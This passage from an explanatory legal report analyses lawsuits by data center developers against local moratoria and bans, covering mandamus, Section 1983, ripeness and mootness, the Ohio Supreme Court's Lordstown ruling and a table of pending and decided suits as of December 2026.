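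The timing is good evidence that Raeden's application prompted the moratorium, but much weaker evidence that the moratorium was irrational. A city may not notice that its code lacks rules for data centers until somebody proposes one, and Gibraltar can point to the site's closeness to the Humbug Marsh wildlife area and residents' worries about their electricity bills. The developers can answer that a former steel mill is a sensible place for heavy industry. That may well be true, but a judge applying the rational basis test doesn't decide which plan is better.

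Raeden also needs another project to compare its own with. The moratorium covers all data centers, so the companies can't make DC Blox's argument unless Gibraltar let another data center proceed. They could compare their project with other industrial developments that the city kept processing, but the city would then explain why a 100-megawatt data center is different, leaving the companies with the weaker argument about warehouses.

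The companies' due process claim, if they press one, looks better. If Gibraltar's code allowed a data center by right and the application was complete in February, they could argue that the city owed them a decision. But if approval was up to the city's judgment, *EJS Properties* is precedent against their claim.

A legal expert cited in *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium* (Allnutt, 2026) said that moratoria typically hold up in court and that the suit might be meant to get the city to negotiate. That seems a fair reading of the constitutional claims. The city's position is less secure under Michigan law, because its moratorium is twice as long as any that the state's appellate courts have reportedly accepted.

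Gibraltar could still grant a waiver or rescind the moratorium, as Planet Detroit (2026) noted in March. If it does neither, the moratorium will expire in March 2027, perhaps before a judge rules on the merits. The companies would then have little reason to seek an order lifting it, but under *First English* they could still claim compensation if they showed that the year's delay had been a taking. At an annual discount rate of 8 percent, the delay alone would have cost the landowner about 7 percent of the site's value.

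## Courts, remedies and how the lawsuits have ended

A developer stopped by a moratorium or a ban can ask a court to make officials process its application, to strike down the measure, or to award money. Many developers ask for all three in one lawsuit, but even a developer that wins may not get its data center built.

### Making officials act

Mandamus is well suited to a developer whose main complaint is that staff have stopped working on its plans. In Ohio, the developer must show that it has a clear right to what it is asking for, that the officials have a clear duty to provide it, and that no ordinary lawsuit would be adequate. It can file directly in the state supreme court, which avoids years of appeals.

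A developer that wins in court usually gets a decision on its application rather than an approval. A judge may order officials to issue the permit if the code allows data centers by right and the plans meet the written standards. When officials have discretion, a judge can order them to vote on the application but can't tell them how to vote.

Data center opponents have had more success with mandamus in Ohio than developers have. The Ohio Supreme Court ordered Trenton's council to put the charter amendment to voters. In August 2026 it also ordered the village of Ashville to send the county elections board a petition for a referendum on a data center agreement. Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* (2026) explains that the village's fiscal officer had no authority to reject the petition herself. The court did not decide whether the agreement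 was subject to a referendum. Residents lost in September, when the court kept an initiative to add data center rules to Wilmington's zoning code off the November ballot, according to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Daily Case Announcements Archive* (2026). A court can order an official to perform a simple duty like forwarding a petition far more easily than it can order a village to review a billion-dollar project.

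### Having the measure declared void

A developer can also ask a state court for a declaratory judgment that the measure is invalid. This remedy suits claims that a county had no power to act, skipped a hearing or left out required findings. A ruling that voids the whole measure frees every developer from it, while an exemption like the one in Chatham County, North Carolina, helps only the company that sued.

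These suits often have short filing deadlines. New Jersey generally allows 45 days to challenge a municipal action, and Hexa sued Monroe Township 44 days after the council voted for the ban.

A council that loses over procedure can usually try again, as Imperial County did. Procedural mistakes can hurt developers too. In Virginia, a court voided the rezoning for a data center development near a Civil War battlefield because the public notice was inadequate, according to Napoli Shkolnik. The developer lost on appeal and abandoned the project.

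### Section 1983

Section 1983, a federal civil rights law from 1871, lets people sue state and local officials for violating their federal rights. Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), plaintiffs have also been able to sue a city or county over its official policies, including ordinances. A developer can seek an injunction, damages and attorney's fees, but it has to prove a violation of federal law. A federal judge may agree to hear related state claims in the same case.

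The remedy depends on which right the town violated. For a due process or equal protection violation, a judge can order the town to stop enforcing the measure. For a taking, the usual remedy is money, so a developer can win a takings case without getting permission to build. Awards can be much smaller than the sums developers demand. RCM Hill asked Hill County, Texas, for $100 million. In *City of Monterey v. Del Monte Dunes* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $1.45 million to a developer after the California city had repeatedly turned down its plans for an oceanfront site. Council members are normally immune from damages for their votes, so the money comes from the town or its insurer.

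A town can usually avoid being ordered to pay the developer's legal fees by repealing its moratorium early. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Virginia drivers could not recover their fees after the legislature repealed the state law they had challenged, because they had won only a preliminary injunction and not a lasting judgment. RCM Hill had not won even a preliminary order when Hill County repealed its moratorium. The county still agreed to pay it $100,000 in fees, presumably to end the damages claim, which the repeal had not removed.

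### Ripeness after *Knick*

A claim is ripe when the dispute has developed far enough for a court to decide it. Until 2019, landowners had to seek compensation in state court before a takings claim was ripe for federal court. Losing in state court then usually barred the federal suit.

The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), a challenge to a Pennsylvania township's order that owners of private cemeteries admit the public during the day. The court held, five to four, that an owner can sue under section 1983 as soon as a government takes property without paying for it. A data center developer can therefore bring a takings claim directly in federal court.

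*Knick* left the final-decision requirement in place, but in *Pakdel v. City and County of San Francisco* (2021) the court called it "relatively modest". An owner only has to show that the government has settled how its rules apply to the land, and need not have followed every local appeal procedure. A developer can probably show this if a town has returned its application unread and no waiver is available, but a company that has bought land and never applied will find it harder.

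Even the first developer may have a ripe claim only for the delay. The town hasn't yet decided whether to allow the project after the moratorium, so a claim for the land's whole value as a data center site would usually be premature.

### When the pause ends before the case

A case becomes moot when a court can no longer give the plaintiff any useful relief. Challenges to moratoria are especially likely to become moot because many moratoria last a year or less. Bristolville 25 Developer's suit against Lordstown, Ohio, took more than eleven months to reach judgment, even though the company filed directly in the state's highest court. A six-month moratorium could have expired long before then.

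Federal courts make exceptions to the rule against deciding moot cases. In *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle* (1982), the Supreme Court decided a challenge to a Texas city's licensing rule for amusement arcades after the city had repealed it, because the city could have reenacted it. Judges may also hear the kind of dispute that always ends before a court can decide it, if the same plaintiff is likely to face it again. A developer whose town has already renewed its moratorium twice has a decent argument for that exception. Many state courts will decide a moot question if it is important enough to the public.

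A developer's simplest protection is a claim for damages for the delay, which survives the end of the moratorium. Nashville's moratorium ran until December 1, 2026, so DC Blox no longer needs an order lifting it, but its request for damages and its challenge to the permanent rules don't depend on the moratorium still being in force.

A developer can prove that a moratorium was illegal and still lose its project if the town adopts stricter permanent rules before the court decides the case. New York courts, for example, generally apply the zoning in force at the time of their decision, unless officials delayed the application in bad faith.

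### Lordstown

Lordstown, a village in northeastern Ohio, won the first known ruling by a state's highest court in a developer's suit over a data center moratorium. Bristolville, a New York company, had bought industrial land there in February 2025 to build four three-story data centers. The project would cost $3.6 billion and extend into a neighboring township, according to Litowitz's *AI developer’s zoning suit to move ahead*. Bristolville offered $10.8 million for the village's water system and predicted 120 permanent jobs.

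The case depended on the steps in the village's approval process. A developer first submits plans for the village engineer and other officials to review. The developer and officials then work out details such as utilities, stormwater and safety. Next, the planning and zoning commission votes on a final site plan. The developer can apply for a zoning permit only if the commission approves that plan.

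#### From ban to moratorium

Bristolville delivered its draft site plan on October 20, 2025, when the code still allowed data centers but a proposed ban was already before the council. The next day the zoning administrator, Kellie Bordner, told the company by email that her office could not proceed until the council had decided on the ban. The ban had received its second reading by then, according to the Marietta Times' *Village with data center moratorium won’t have to consider site plan* (2026).

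The council adopted the ban on November 3, exempting data centers that already existed or were under construction. Bristolville sued on November 12, asking the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus ordering the village to review Bristolville's plan under the old rules. On November 17, the court gave the village until November 21 to respond, according to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Case Announcements* (2025).

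After the ban passed, Bordner sent the plan to the village engineer. The village solicitor, Matthew Ries, told the company that the review was going ahead but that the ban would probably prohibit the project.

On December 1 the council voted unanimously to repeal the ban. WFMJ's *Lordstown answers data center developer’s legal action in Ohio Supreme Court* reports that, according to the developers' filings, the ban had been due to take effect two days later. The village's lawyers then argued that the repeal might have resolved the dispute. But the council had also tabled a 180-day moratorium at the December 1 meeting, so Bristolville had good reason to think the village would soon block it again.

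On December 24 the court refused to dismiss the case against the village and Bordner but dropped Ries from the suit. It also granted an alternative writ, an order that moves a mandamus case to evidence and written arguments. The company's lawyer, Cary Snyder, called this a win and told Litowitz that the two sides might settle. They had discussed the project twice that month.

Lordstown's council held a hearing on the moratorium on January 5, 2026, and adopted it. The pause was due to expire on July 4, but in June the council used an emergency reading to extend it for another 180 days from July 5. Only one person commented at the public hearing, according to The Vindicator's *Lordstown extends data center moratorium* (2026). If the council had let the pause lapse in July, the court might not have needed to decide the case.

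#### What the court decided

On October 20, 2026, exactly a year after Bristolville delivered its plan, the court unanimously refused the writ in *State ex rel. Bristolville 25 Developer v. Lordstown*. Bristolville had not completed the steps required before it could apply for a zoning permit, so the village had no duty to consider its proposal while the moratorium was in force, according to *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026), a summary by the court's news service, Court News Ohio.

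Bristolville relied on *Gibson v. Oberlin*, the 1960 decision protecting permit applicants. Prologis could cite the same decision in Trenton. Bristolville also cited a 1941 case in which a city used an emergency ordinance to block a commercial building after the owner's first permit expired. The court ordered a new permit because the city hadn't followed its own procedure for changing zoning.

The justices said Bristolville had misapplied both cases, but that its arguments might have established a duty to act if it had finished the preliminary steps. *Gibson* therefore still matters for a developer with a real permit application. Prologis already has a zoning certificate and permits, so it is in a much better position than Bristolville was.

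The ruling means that Lordstown could enforce its moratorium against a developer that had reached only the first stage of site plan review. It does not establish that the village's earlier ban was legal. The council had repealed the ban, and Bristolville was asking the court to decide which rules applied to its plan, not whether a village may exclude data centers permanently. The moratorium might also not survive every other challenge, such as a claim that it lasted too long or amounted to a taking.

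Some accounts of the ruling are much broader. *High court supports Lordstown leaders on data center* (Coupland, 2026) quotes Lordstown's mayor, Jackie Woodward, as saying the ruling set a precedent that "allows each community to decide what they want". The council passed its ban on data centers two weeks after Bristolville delivered its plan, but the Marietta Times reported that the village didn't have to review the plan because a ban was in place at the time. The title of the Court News Ohio summary is also a little misleading, because it refers to a construction application, which Bristolville had not yet been able to file.

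That last fact is also the best objection to the decision. An Ohio village controls the reviews that come before a permit application, so its staff could delay them until the council has changed the law. The decision also gives developers a strong reason to finish those reviews before residents notice the project. Lordstown can reply that its ban was already pending when the plan arrived and that a draft site plan is far from a permit. Its case would have looked weaker if the council had first considered a ban after seeing the plan.

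Bristolville may have other claims. In September 2026 the same court ruled that the developers of a Sheetz gas station could bring a second lawsuit against the city of Centerville for blocking their plans. How much that decision would help a company that has lost a mandamus case depends on the claims in its second lawsuit.

### Commercial Point

K-Nova, a developer with land in Commercial Point, a village south of Columbus, appears to have a stronger mandamus claim. Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court* sets out the company's allegations. The village annexed two parcels in December 2023 and by May 2024 had zoned them only for data centers. On April 1, 2026, K-Nova filed a major site plan and paid a fee of $534,121.85. The zoning administrator certified the plan as complete the next day, which required the council to vote by June 2.

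On April 29 the village sent K-Nova a list of deficiencies, which the company calls contrived and says it answered within a day. On May 4 the council passed an emergency ordinance halting all data center reviews for 18 months, even for complete applications. The village then tried to refund the fee, but K-Nova refused it. The company asked the Ohio Supreme Court to order an immediate vote on the site plan.

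K-Nova can point to a certified filing and a fixed deadline, neither of which Bristolville had. After Lordstown, the village's best reply is that even a complete site plan is only a step toward a permit. K-Nova would answer that it is seeking the vote due by June 2 under the village's own code, and that it has done everything the code required to get one. That seems the better argument if the code makes the deadline mandatory, but K-Nova would still have to show that the moratorium couldn't suspend the deadline.

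The zoning also makes the pause unusually harsh. Most landowners can build something else during a data center moratorium, but K-Nova says it can't. If it brought a takings claim, the village would have trouble arguing that the land had other uses.

No outcome is known. The Supreme Court of Ohio's announcements through November 20, 2026 list no ruling in the case, although some entries don't identify the parties. The moratorium will run until about November 2027 unless the village lifts it.

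### The known lawsuits

Less is known about two other lawsuits in Cave City, Kentucky, where the council passed a one-year moratorium days after an industrial developer submitted plans for a 600-acre, 1.2-gigawatt campus. The developer filed both suits, according to Napoli Shkolnik, and is also challenging the city's earlier annexation of the land. If it won that challenge, the land would presumably be outside the city and not subject to the moratorium.

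A cryptocurrency mining company has sued over a ban in Hawkins County, Tennessee. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* reports that the county banned data centers, but Napoli Shkolnik describes a ban on crypto mining. The difference matters for the company's equal protection claim, because if the ban covers only mining, the company could compare its treatment with that of data centers that use similar equipment.

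The table lists developers' and landowners' suits against local governments. It leaves out suits by residents.

| Place | Measure | Main claim | Court | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | One-year moratorium | County had no power to adopt it | Federal | County repealed it and paid $100,000 in fees; suit dropped |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Refusal to rezone | Exclusion of a lawful use | State | Settled; project allowed |
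| Imperial County, California | 45-day freeze, extended to a year | No proper finding of a threat | State | Developer won in August; county reinstated the freeze in October |
| Chatham County, North Carolina | 12-month moratorium | Vested rights | State | Judge exempted the developer |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Ban, then a moratorium through 2026 | Duty to review under the old rules | Ohio Supreme Court | Village won in October |
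| Nashville, Tennessee | Moratorium and new permanent rules | Due process, equal protection and vested rights | Federal | Dismissed at least in part in October; result of December 1 hearing not known |
| Commercial Point, Ohio | 18-month moratorium | Duty to vote on a complete site plan | Ohio Supreme Court | No ruling known |
| Trenton, Ohio | Charter ban above 25 megawatts | Existing permits and spending | Federal | No ruling known |
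| Monroe Township, New Jersey | Ban | Constitutional and state zoning claims | Federal | Undecided in mid-November |
| Andover Township, New Jersey | Ban | Arbitrary reversal | State | No ruling known |
| Gibraltar, Michigan | One-year moratorium | City targeted one application | Federal | No ruling known |
| Wixom, Michigan | Six-month moratorium | Violation of the state zoning act | Federal | No ruling known |
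| Eagan, Minnesota | One-year moratorium | City lacked authority | Not reported | No ruling known |
| Cave City, Kentucky | One-year moratorium | Challenges to the moratorium and annexation | Not reported | No ruling known |
| Hawkins County, Tennessee | Ban | Due process and equal protection | Not reported | No ruling known |

Nine of the 15 disputes have no known ruling or settlement. Two ended by agreement, both in small rural places facing very large projects. Hill County gave up its moratorium without approving a data center, while Saline Township had to accept one.

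Lawsuits have also produced quick repeals. Hill County repealed its moratorium eight days after RCM Hill sued, and Lordstown repealed its ban 19 days after Bristolville sued. Lordstown replaced the ban with a moratorium, an option Hill County probably didn't have, and went on to win.

Courts have ruled in four of the disputes, and local governments have won two and lost two. None of the rulings decided whether a local government may ban data centers permanently, and none found that a moratorium was a taking. Imperial County lost because of its findings. Lordstown won because the developer hadn't reached the permit stage, and Nashville won a dismissal partly because DC Blox was unclear about its property interest.

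Four evenly split rulings are also too few to give a reliable estimate of a developer's chance of winning. Even if they were a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the developers' success rate would run from about 7 percent to 93 percent. But the rulings aren't a random sample. A county whose own attorney doubts its authority will often repeal its moratorium or settle before a judge can rule, so some of the weakest moratoria never get a ruling. Developers with weak claims may never sue, or may wait out a short moratorium.

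About 500 communities have paused or banned data centers, so the table covers roughly 3 percent of them. It probably overstates the share of huge projects and nine-figure claims, because reporters are more likely to notice those. It includes no suits from Pennsylvania or New York, where courts have ruled most clearly for and against the developers' argument about bans. The Lordstown ruling is the only one so far that binds other courts, and it does so only in Ohio.
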